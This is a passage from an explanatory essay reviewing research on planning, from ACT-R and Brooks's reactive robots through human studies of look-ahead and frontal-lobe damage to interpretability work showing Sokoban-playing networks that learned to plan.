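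Older versions of ACT-R kept these waiting goals on a stack, with the newest on top. Finishing one goal uncovered the one below, and goals on the stack never faded as other memories did. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that psychologists had treated a simplifying assumption as a finding. Early researchers wanted to study how people break problems down, so they assumed that goals would be available when needed. Altmann and Trafton switched off ACT-R's stack and stored goals as ordinary memories.

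In ACT-R, a memory's activation depends on how often and how recently the model has used it:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + … + 1/√tₙ)

where t₁ to tₙ are the times in seconds since each use. The most active goal directs behaviour, although random noise sometimes puts a rival ahead.

Suppose that a model used an old goal nine times, all about 100 seconds before a new goal arises. The sum in brackets for the old goal is then 0.9 and falls slowly. The new goal, used once, has a sum of 1 after one second, but its sum drops below the old goal's after 1.25 seconds, and the model returns to the old goal. If the model rehearses the new goal so that it starts with three uses, the new goal stays ahead for 12.5 seconds. Rehearsal takes time, and too much of it makes a finished goal compete with later ones. A goal that has waited a long time needs a boost from a cue, which must be present both when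 the model sets the goal aside and when the model returns to that goal.

Altmann and Trafton tested a simulation of this kind, which could solve the Tower of Hanoi without a goal stack, against people's times and errors on the puzzle. Anderson, Kushmerick and Lebiere had earlier found that timings on the same puzzle fitted ACT-R's hierarchical goals, but they recognised that the puzzle's own structure might produce the pattern. A stack also does not easily explain why people systematically forget certain kinds of goals. *Interruption of the tower of London task* reports that people doing a similar puzzle took longer to recover a goal the longer they had left it.

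The simulation shows that a program can work backwards from a distant outcome without a part reserved for planning or even for goals, whichever account is right about people. The program stores its goals with its other memories, and a different goal may control its behavior a few seconds later. It still depends on rules for breaking a problem into subgoals.

### Robots without plans

Soar and ACT-R have no planning module, but they can still plan. In the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to show how much a robot could do without planning. His subsumption architecture consists of layers of simple machines that link sensors to motors. Engineers first get a basic layer working, such as one that avoids obstacles, and then add others on top. Fixed connections let one layer override another.

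David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist and critic of the approach, illustrates it in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991) with an artificial insect that eats sugar and lives among slow predators. One layer makes it wander, one makes it feed when it senses sugar, and one makes it run from predators. If something looms in front of it, a "stop short" layer takes over the motors. The insect never predicts the results of its actions, though an observer would think it was choosing between several goals. The designers wired in the layers' order of priority, and the insect's surroundings trigger one layer or another.

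Brooks extended his claim beyond insects to people. By Kirsh's account, he held that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no symbolic reasoning, and that a machine can use the world as its memory by looking again whenever it needs to know something. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later explanation that he rejected explicit representations of goals but allowed partial models of the world. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that the real difference in these robots was their lack of central control. Such a robot might reliably reach food from many starting points without containing a single stored objective that a search could find.

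Philip Agre and David Chapman applied similar ideas to Pengo, a video game in which the player moves a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. The situation changes constantly, so a long plan would soon be out of date. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) describe a program that plays the game with what they call "apparently planful activity" and no explicit model of the world. Pengi represents things by their relation to itself and to what it is doing, such as the block it is pushing, and doesn't track the identity of every block and bee. The same rule then applies to any block in that role, so the program doesn't have to store a separate response for each one.

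This saving matters because the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg objected to universal plans, which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation. His objection also applies to the warehouse table once corridors can close. Ginsberg extended his criticism to Pengi, and Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that plans are neither necessary nor necessarily useful for activity. Agre was more cautious about people, who he thought do regularly make and use plans in the everyday sense.

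### Tasks that outrun perception

Kirsh accepted that designs like these could go further than most AI researchers expected. A player can solve a jigsaw puzzle, which seems to require thought, by looking for the right corners and trying pieces. The player has no reason to look ahead, because the fit shows at once whether a piece belongs and a correct placement never spoils a later one.

Kirsh argued that a task has to meet two conditions for this to work. The surroundings must contain enough cues to pick out a suitable action, and that action must have no irreversible bad effects further on. He listed kinds of activity that break these conditions:

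- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- following a recipe or advice, which another person gives from a different viewpoint
- solving problems such as how to make room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activities such as conversation or music, which don't simply respond to the surroundings

Making tea for guests involves both kinds of activity. Someone has to count the guests, check that there are enough cups, water and biscuits, and load the tray so that nothing falls or spills on the way to the sitting room. Once everything is ready, they can pour and stir using perception alone.

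The stricter warehouse test, with its dead end in the eighth row, does not meet Kirsh's second condition. From the seventh row, the cart cannot see which corridor leads to the dead end. A cart with a little memory could store the advance announcement of the closure and avoid that junction, but if the closure were several rows further on, the cart might have to work out which earlier turns lead to it.

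Kirsh was defending concepts more than planning, which limits what his objection shows. He pointed out that recalling a similar case, taking advice or leaving oneself a reminder involves thinking about absent things without running through possible futures. He also granted that a simple machine with internal states can anticipate a simple future. He thought such machines become unreliable when the future branches in complicated ways, because the same present situation then gives reasons for conflicting actions.

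People can also arrange their surroundings so that they have to think less. Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, studied how the conventions that agents maintain in their surroundings simplify the computation behind an activity. A cook who always puts unwashed vegetables on the left of the sink can tell from their position what to do next. The cook then has less to remember, but someone had to establish the arrangement, and it helps only with tasks that recur.

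### Planners on top of reactive layers

Many later robots combined reactive control with planning. One influential design, used in the 3T architecture of the mid-1990s, had three layers. The bottom layer, a skill manager, runs continuous behaviours such as moving to a position or keeping an arm aligned. The middle layer, a sequencer, turns each task into a series of skills and waits for events that show how the skills are going. The top layer, a planner, has a world model and an agenda of goals and passes tasks down to the sequencer.

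For a space robot, the planner might choose the task of travelling to a camera site. The sequencer then turns on the thrusters, activates the skill that flies the robot to the right coordinates and waits for a signal that the arm is aligned. The planner does not need to predict every movement, and it can run slowly because the skills keep controlling the robot while it plans.

Shakey already had this layered structure, with prepared skills at the bottom, PLANEX to monitor each step and STRIPS to plan. The newer designs made the lower layers much better at handling a changing world. Their builders made an engineering decision to keep a planner because some tasks still required choices about steps far ahead. Soar combines fast responses with look-ahead in a single process, so combining them does not require a separate planning layer.

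### The dispute over making coffee

Kirsh thought people could pour and stir without thought, but even a routine has an order, and people can't always see which step comes next. Someone who has just stirred sugar into a cup has to know whether they are making coffee, which still needs cream, or tea, which is ready. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether keeping track of the steps requires explicit goals.

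In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), Cooper and Shallice defended a model they had published in 2000. The model is a hierarchy of schemas, each representing a familiar action sequence. "Make coffee" sits at the top, "add sugar" below it, and "pick up the spoon" lower still. A schema becomes active when the schema above it supports it or a suitable object is in view, and it suppresses competing schemas. Goals link the levels. For example, the goal of sweetening the coffee can activate either the schema for using a sugar packet or the one for using a sugar bowl.

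When the researchers disturbed the balance between these influences, the model left steps out, repeated them, did them too early or used the wrong object. People make the same kinds of mistake, especially after certain brain injuries.

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, showed that a neural network could perform such a routine without built-in schemas or goals. At each step, the network received a description of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and produced an action such as picking something up, pouring or looking elsewhere. The hidden units between input and output also received their own activations from the previous step. These recurrent connections gave the network a memory of what it had been doing.

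The researchers trained the network on correct sequences for making coffee and tea. In the coffee sequences, sugar and cream could come in either order after the coffee grounds. Tea got sugar but no cream. The actions for adding sugar were the same in both drinks, so while adding sugar, the network had to keep track of which drink it was making in its hidden activations. It learned to do this, and it used the same units to track its position within each smaller sequence.

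Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to those activations. With a little noise, the network made mistakes mostly where one part of the task ended and another began. It might finish adding sugar and then put cream in the tea, because the noise had degraded the network's record of which drink it was making. With more noise, its behaviour became fragmented and it left out more steps, as happens in patients with severe action disorders.

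Noise in the middle of a subtask had time to grow before the network's next decision. This led to the unexpected prediction that an interruption in the middle of adding sugar should cause more slips than one at the end. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this by repeatedly interrupting people as they made coffee. Their result is good evidence for the network's account of how people lose their place, though it does not rule out every model with explicit goals.

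In their 2006 reply, Cooper and Shallice used arguments and new simulations to compare the two models. They maintained that schemas and goals must exist explicitly and cause behaviour, because otherwise a model cannot explain how flexible people are. In their own model, a goal of sweetening the drink makes the packet and the bowl interchangeable. A network that learns whole sequences can make the same substitution only if it has learned in training that the two sequences serve the same purpose. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argued that the coffee network's training was implausible and that the network could not account for goal-directed behaviour. It proposed training networks by reward rather than adding a built-in hierarchy. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted a routine to new circumstances quite readily,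 and links the results to a model closer to Cooper and Shallice's.

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that their critics had mistaken superficial details of one network for essential features of the theory. That is a reasonable defence of recurrent networks in general, since different training could teach a network more flexible routines. It is a weaker defence of the 2004 network, which learned to copy sequences and had no reward or other measure of whether the drink turned out right. That network's success shows that a system can complete a familiar multi-step task in the right order without explicit goals, but not that the network would keep trying to make coffee if something unfamiliar went wrong.

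Neither side's model plans ahead. In Cooper and Shallice's model, goals help select among familiar actions, and the wider theory behind it assigns new or difficult situations to a separate supervisory system. The two sides therefore disagree about whether routine action needs explicit goals. Both models are evidence against the idea that every long sequence of actions requires planning while the system acts.

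### Where planning was needed

The programs that did not plan succeeded when they could choose the next action from their surroundings or a memory of recent steps. Brooks's robots and Pengi could respond to constant change because each new situation provided new cues. The coffee network could follow a long routine because its training had covered the order of the steps. None was shown to work out an unfamiliar sequence in which an early step was useful only because of a later one.

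In simple worlds, Shakey, Soar agents and ACT-R models could take steps that led away from a goal in order to reach it. To fetch a box, Shakey first had to move away from the place where the box had to go, and the Tower of Hanoi requires similar moves. Shakey had a separate planner for this, while Soar and ACT-R used general machinery together with knowledge about actions and goals. Premise 3 is therefore false of hand-built programs, although they do support the narrower claim that some unfamiliar tasks require some kind of planning. They don't show how much a trained network could do by habit, since training can store far more responses than a programmer could write.

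## How people plan, and what brain damage takes away

People are the best example we have of agents that can pursue a harmful aim for years. Nobody designed the human brain, so a planning module in a person would have to be a separate part of the brain that evolved for planning. If people have such a part, that would support premise 3, but if they can pursue long-term aims without one, an AI system might be able to as well.

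### Two choices and a rare transition

Psychologists can't watch a plan form, so they look for choices that planning would explain but habit would not. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the most influential test of this kind, now called the two-step task. Each of 17 volunteers played about 200 rounds, making two choices per round. The first choice was between two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30%, and the other did the reverse. Each screen offered two options, each with its own chance of paying out money. Those chances drifted slowly, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

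Suppose someone picks the left symbol, which usually leads to pink, but this time it leads to blue, where the person wins money. A model-free chooser repeats whatever came before a reward, so it becomes more likely to pick the left symbol again. A model-based chooser takes into account that the right symbol leads to blue more often, so it becomes more likely to switch.

Suppose a model-based chooser expects a 0.5 chance of winning on the pink screen and a 0.4 chance on the blue one, and the win raises its estimate for blue to 0.6.

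| Symbol | Value before the win | Value after the win |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 |
| Right | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57 |

The win makes both symbols more attractive, but it raises the appeal of the right one more, so the preference reverses. After a win that followed a common transition, both choosers would repeat their first choice, so that case would not distinguish them.

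The volunteers' choices reflected both strategies. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that blended the two, the median volunteer's choices were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

The researchers also scanned the volunteers' brains. A signal in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions that matched the volunteers' choices. The researchers had expected it to reflect model-free learning alone. Although their experiment popularized the contrast between two systems, Daw and colleagues took this result as evidence against a separate model-free learner and suggested that the brain integrates the two more closely.

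### Other ways to make the same choices

The review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes two objections to the idea that people use a mixture of model-based and model-free methods. Sophisticated model-free learning can produce choices that look model-based, and people who seem model-free may be planning with mistaken beliefs about how the task works.

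The review also describes the successor representation, a method that falls between the two strategies. For each action, it stores how often the chooser can expect to visit each later state, and it combines that record with the current rewards. In the two-step task, the record for the left symbol would be "pink 0.7, blue 0.3", and the sums would be the same as those in the table. The chooser would respond correctly to the rare transition without simulating anything step by step. But if someone swapped the two symbols' destinations, the chooser would have to relearn the record.

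Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, proposed another explanation, that a habit is a practised sequence of actions and a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and whole sequences. Someone who has just won may repeat the same two actions as a unit, whichever screen appears in between. Dezfouli and Balleine found evidence for this account in a two-stage task. If they are right, habits serve as parts of plans instead of competing with them.

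The original task also gives people little reason to plan, because model-based planning does not improve performance on it, according to simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016). In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues gave a version of the task to 49 people with brain damage and 20 healthy people with an average age of 62. They found no significant model-based planning in any group, including the healthy one. Yet every group responded more slowly after a rare transition, which suggests that people had learned which screen usually followed which choice, as planning requires.

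The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how much people plan in general. Tasks that reward looking further ahead give better evidence.

### Branches that begin with a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied how people plan when there are too many possible sequences of moves to consider. Their 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, each key always led to the same next box and brought a fixed gain or loss. The task was to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences. On half the trials the volunteers had to choose the whole sequence before making any move, so they could not react to each box as they reached it.

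The largest gain was 140. The largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Suppose one pair of moves loses 70 and then gains 140, for a total of 70, while another gains 20 and then loses 20, for a total of zero. Someone who stops thinking about the first pair once they reach the loss will value it at −70 and choose the second pair.

The volunteers often did this. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. Huys and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that people sometimes stop looking ahead, and that they stop more often just after a large loss. Their best model, which also assumed that people are drawn to boxes that had paid well before, predicted 91%. They call stopping at a loss "pruning", like cutting a branch off a tree of possible futures.

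Pruning did no harm in the group with the loss of 140, because an equally good sequence always avoided that loss. It did the most harm in the group with the loss of 70, where the best sequence often passed through the loss, yet people in that group pruned just as much. They also treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but this did not explain the pruning. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex that large losses trigger whether or not it serves the person's aims.

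A search program can prune without this fault. Alpha-beta search, for example, drops a move only after proving that it is worse than one already examined. In people, a reflex outside the planning process seems to interrupt the search, which makes it harder to separate a human planner from the rest of the mind. But the experiment also shows that people look ahead several moves, since full look-ahead predicted their choices better than chance even on some of the longest problems.

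### How far people look ahead

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether expert chess players search further ahead than novices or just recognise more patterns. Chess is hard to model precisely, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to search them all.

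Their model of a player rates each position by counting useful patterns, such as three in a row with a gap. It then looks ahead along the most promising line of play and drops weak branches. It also skips some patterns at random, to mimic lapses of attention. After being fitted to 40 people, the model predicted 41% of their moves in games not used for the fitting, far better than chance. In a separate experiment, ten players tended to look at the squares covered by the model's search. This is good evidence that people search in this game, since habit alone would give them no reason to look at squares for moves several turns ahead.

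Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players did not get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. Data from 1,000 users of a phone app also showed deeper planning and fewer oversights with practice.

The fitted depth was four to six moves, counting both players' moves, which is more than players report. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that the later moves are planned much more vaguely than the first few. When they let the model stop searching once its decision was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. The finding that depth increases with practice is therefore more reliable than the exact number of moves.

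People seem to look less far ahead in games they have never played. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 302 people play some of 40 unfamiliar board games once each, along with noughts and crosses. A model that looked one move ahead, and evaluated each move by whether it helped the player or blocked the opponent, predicted their moves better than a model that searched about five moves deep. The one-move model was the best of three models in 37 of the 41 games. The deeper model also used a more expert way of judging positions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Late in the games, when fewer moves were left to consider, deeper versions did about as well.

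People can look further ahead when a problem requires it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) reports an experiment in which people collected gems in problems that required planning depths from one to eight. At every depth, people's initial plans best matched those of a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. Human look-ahead therefore depends on practice, time and the task, and a person who plays one game by instinct may plan many moves ahead in another.

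### A short search with remembered values

Looking a few steps ahead is more useful if the planner has a good idea of what usually happens after that. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people plan k steps and then use a value learned from experience for everything that follows. They call this plan-until-habit. The value of a first action is

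r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏH

where r₀ to rₖ₋₁ are the rewards that the person predicts for the first k steps and H is the remembered value of continuing from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the importance of later rewards. If k is zero, the choice is pure habit. If k is large enough to reach the end of the task, it is pure planning.

Suppose someone is walking home and can go over a bridge or through a park. Each route has three legs, which normally take 5, 5 and 10 minutes over the bridge and 8, 5 and 10 through the park. The walker has read that road works have doubled the last leg of the bridge route to 20 minutes, but has not walked that way since. The estimates below are in minutes, where fewer is better, and leave out the discount.

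| Legs planned | Bridge | Park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 | bridge |
| 1 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 8 + 15 = 23 | bridge |
| 2 | 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 | 8 + 5 + 10 = 23 | bridge |
| 3 | 5 + 5 + 20 = 30 | 8 + 5 + 10 = 23 | park |

Anyone who plans fewer than three legs ahead takes the bridge, even though they know about the road works. After a few slow walks, they remember the bridge route as slower and choose the park without planning. By using remembered values, a person who searches only a few steps ahead can still take account of distant outcomes, provided those outcomes are familiar, so their horizon can be much longer than their look-ahead.

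Keramati and colleagues tested the idea by adding a third step to the two-step task. After a win, a full planner tries to return to the final state where the reward was. Someone who plans one step and then relies on habit, a strategy called plan-until-habit, tries to return to the middle state before it, even if that state rarely leads to the same final one. Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the model that best fit the first choice combined full planning with plan-until-habit, without pure habit. The group with less time relied more on plan-until-habit.

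These groups were small, but the result fits the common experience of falling back on routine under pressure. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) extends the theory to the effects of practice. As remembered values become more accurate, further planning adds less, so people should gradually look less far ahead.

People may also plan before they have a choice to make. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that the brain simulates possible paths when a reward arrives and during rests between trials. If those simulations update remembered values, a later choice can benefit from them without any planning at that moment, which is a human form of amortised planning.

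### Goals that last for years

Someone training to be a surgeon pursues one goal for more than a decade, yet no experiment has found people searching thousands of steps ahead. People can pursue such distant goals partly because they don't make the whole plan at once.

Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth (1979), in *A Cognitive Model of Planning*, asked people to think aloud while planning a day of errands in an imaginary town. People moved back and forth between details and the overall plan, whereas a planner like Shakey's would start from the goal and work out what it required. Someone might settle a detail early, notice that two shops were close together, and then rearrange the whole day around that. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning. In their model, many small processes called specialists share a record of the plan, and each can add to it when the record contains something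 it can use. The plan comes from their combined contributions, though another process selects which specialist acts next.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explained in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) why an unfinished plan is useful. Someone who decides to become a surgeon does not yet know which hospital they will train at or which bus they will take to get there. The decision still rules out conflicting options, such as a job abroad that starts next month, and raises new questions, such as how to pay for medical school. It is also fairly stable, because the person doesn't reconsider their career every morning. They fill in the details when they need them, and each one may take only a few steps of look-ahead to work out.

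A commitment is useless if it doesn't come to mind at the right moment. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a simple remedy, which is deciding in advance what to do if a certain situation arises. For example, "I want to exercise more" becomes "if it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go to the pool." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of if-then intentions and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who made an if-then intention did better than about 74% of those who didn't.

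The effect can be much smaller in everyday settings. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) found in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* that asking employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination raised the vaccination rate from 33% to about 37%.

A person who forms an if-then intention does the planning in advance. When Monday evening comes, they need only recognise the situation and act, much as a Soar agent applies a rule it learned from an earlier look-ahead. Calendars, deadlines and other people's expectations can also provide the reminder. People can therefore pursue distant goals while looking only a short way ahead, if they keep their commitments stable and recall them when they matter. Those abilities may be as important for a determined agent as searching through possible futures.

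### Patients who could not run errands

Brain damage can show whether these abilities depend on special machinery. Much of the evidence concerns the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes.

In *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three people whose head injuries had damaged this area. All three scored in the normal range or above on tests of perception, language, memory and intelligence. Two also did well on tests that psychologists use to detect frontal damage. But all three had trouble organising their everyday lives.

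The researchers sent the patients to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, finding out some facts and being at a certain place at a certain time. They also had to follow rules, such as not entering a shop except to buy something. In another test, they had to divide 15 minutes among six tasks. No single part was difficult, but the patients did badly on both tests. They often spent so long on one task that they had too little time for the others.

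Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor motivation and forgetting the instructions. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them reminded them. If-then intentions are meant to solve this problem. An examiner who gave these patients only the standard tests could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Puzzles test look-ahead more directly. In the Tower of London, which Shallice introduced in 1982, a player moves coloured balls between three pegs to match a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Shallice found that people with damage to the left frontal lobe did worse than other patients. The player has to work out a sequence before moving, so the result looks like evidence for a planner in the frontal lobes.

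### One planner or several control functions

Some people take these findings to mean that frontal damage can destroy a planner and leave the rest of the mind intact. The errand patients support this, since their language, memory and intelligence seemed unimpaired. Alternatively, planning may draw on several general functions, such as attention, keeping a goal in mind and resisting a tempting move, so that damage to any of them would look like damage to a planner.

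In *Are the Frontal Lobes Implicated in "Planning" Functions?*, Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman (1995) tested the alternative on the closely related Tower of Hanoi. Their patients with frontal damage solved fewer problems than healthy people but seemed to use the same strategy. They had trouble when the right move took a disc away from its final position. Goel and Grafman concluded that the patients failed to see or resolve a conflict between the goal and a step towards it, and that the results did not show that they had lost the ability to look ahead.

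John Duncan and colleagues found a different problem in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996). People watched pairs of letters and digits appear side by side and had to read out the letters on one side. Later, a plus or minus sign showed which side to watch next. Some people ignored the sign, although they could state the rule when asked. Duncan called this goal neglect. It occurred in patients with frontal damage, but also in healthy people, especially those who scored low on tests of general reasoning. The task involves almost no look-ahead, so goal neglect is better explained by difficulty acting on a known goal than by the loss of a planner. The same difficulty might also make someone fail at errands.

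Holton and colleagues separated some of these functions within a single task. They compared ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with eight patients who had damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. All played the four-in-a-row game against a computer. The patients with ventromedial damage played worse than both other groups. The clearest difference was that they overlooked more patterns on the board, such as a chance to win or a need to block. They also looked less far ahead than the patients with other damage, but the difference from healthy people could have been due to chance. There was no clear sign that they misjudged the value of the patterns they noticed.

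These results fit the loss of several functions better than the loss of one planner. A patient who had lost only a search process would still see that the opponent has three in a row. But ten patients are too few to rule out smaller differences, and natural injuries don't follow the boundaries of brain functions. Holton and colleagues suggest that the damaged region may coordinate simulations that take place elsewhere, such as in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. If so, the damaged region would be part of the planning machinery but not a complete planner.

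Research on healthy brains also suggests that planning is spread across several regions. Kuperwajs and colleagues list the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and even the visual cortex as contributing to planning, and most of these also serve other purposes. For instance, when a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, cells in its hippocampus represent successive places along the possible paths ahead. The same cells represent the rat's current position when it is running.

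People therefore resemble Soar more than Shakey, because the parts of the brain they use to look ahead seem to have other functions too. Some of those parts are clearly specialised, and losing them can leave a person unable to organise a morning. But the evidence from brain damage does not show that people have a separate planner, so the human case gives little support to premise 3.

### Planning as something people learn

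A more radical view is that the brain has no built-in general ability to make long-term plans, and that people learn planning from one another. A teenager looks at universities in the last year of school because everyone else is doing so. Someone who orders a cake a week before a party may have learned to do this from other people, without simulating the week in between. On this view, what looks like one general planner is a large collection of such habits. These habits seem directed at goals because people tend to copy others who succeed.

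A strong argument for this view is that learning from reward is difficult when the reward comes months or years after the action, because so much else happens in between. Nobody can learn to save for retirement by trying it several times, but a person can copy a method that worked for others. The view would also explain why people can plan well in one part of life and badly in another.

It is doubtful as a complete account. The evidence for it comes mainly from people's reflections on their own thinking, which are an unreliable guide to how they choose. The account also does not explain why a rat's brain represents paths the animal has not yet taken, since rats do not learn planning from a culture. Nor does it explain how people can plan several moves ahead in laboratory problems they have never seen.

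A narrower version is more plausible. A short, flexible look-ahead may be built into the brain, while people learn from others how to break up a long project, keep a list and check their progress. Much of what lets people pursue a goal for years would then be knowledge they can write down. A language model trained on human writing would have many examples of it to learn from.

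## Planning found in networks trained on games and mazes

If people can plan without a separate planner, a trained network might too. The clearest evidence comes from networks that play games, because researchers know the rules, can work out the best moves, and can edit a network's activations to see how its play changes. They have found that networks trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban learned to plan without being programmed to, and they have found strong signs of the same in a chess network.

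### A puzzle with fatal pushes

In Sokoban, the player walks through a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it. If there is no free target along that wall, the level is already lost, although the player may make many more moves before noticing.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network to play levels with four boxes. The network received an image of the board as input and learned only from rewards, which were 10 for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for moving one off, and −0.01 for each step. It had no simulator or search program. Each of its three layers keeps a grid of activations matching the squares of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before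 every move and carries its activations to the next move.

The researchers compared it with other designs on levels that none of them had seen in training.

| Network | Planning structure built in by designers | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a grid | none | 99% |
| Deep feedforward (ResNet) | none | 96% |
| Simpler feedforward | none | 92% |
| I2A | simulates future moves | 84% |
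| Recurrent, without a grid | none | 74% |
| ATreeC | shaped like a search tree | 57% |
| VIN | copies a standard planning calculation | 56% |

I2A's developers had earlier reported 90% under somewhat different conditions, which would still put it behind the top three. Built-in structure did help early in training on a simpler task, finding a way through large mazes. After a million steps, VIN solved 80% of the mazes and the recurrent grid network solved 30%, but after ten million, VIN solved 97% and the recurrent grid network 99%.

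A high score is weak evidence of planning, because good rules of thumb might solve most levels. Guez and colleagues also tested whether the network could use extra time. They made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, and its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. The board had not changed, so a fixed response to the board would not have improved. The recurrent network without a grid did not improve with the extra steps. Taufeeque and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network with a grid often paused for a few steps on its own, and its plan changed faster during those pauses.

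### Reading and changing a planned route

These tests concern behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Probes that used the raw board instead did far worse, which suggests that the network had computed these directions. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

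When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the decoded routes matched its later moves increasingly well. In one level, the decoded route was first a direct one that was blocked, then a longer one that worked.

To find out whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed the activations g at each square of the short route:

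g′ = g + w

where w is the direction in the activations that the probe had learned to read as "never". They also added the direction for the first step of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's own route: edit | Agent's own route: control | Box's route: edit | Box's route: control |
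|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Some controls succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so part of the effect in the first two layers may come from just disturbing the network. The third-layer result for boxes is hard to explain that way and is strong evidence that the decoded routes guide the agent's behaviour over a whole level.

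The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, since it came mainly from watching examples.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque and colleagues filled much of that gap by tracing the weights that build a plan in a network whose learned values ignore path length. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the whole board. The team found that 59 of these channels store paths. A "push right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will later move right, so researchers can read the plan without a probe.

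The network builds a path in four overlapping steps:

1. Weights that read the board activate a few squares beside the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings one square at a time, forward from each box and backward from each target, until they meet.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow.
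4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In one large level, a path growing backward from the target hit a wall, turned right and hit another wall. The negative values spread back to an earlier junction, and the network found a route that worked. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the path did not retreat, and the finished plan went straight through the wall. In many other cases where a plan was about to fade, the same change kept it active 85.1% of the time for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

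The path channels also matter for performance. Erasing what they had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 random path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. The researchers could change the agent's next action 86.3% of the time by editing the box channels.

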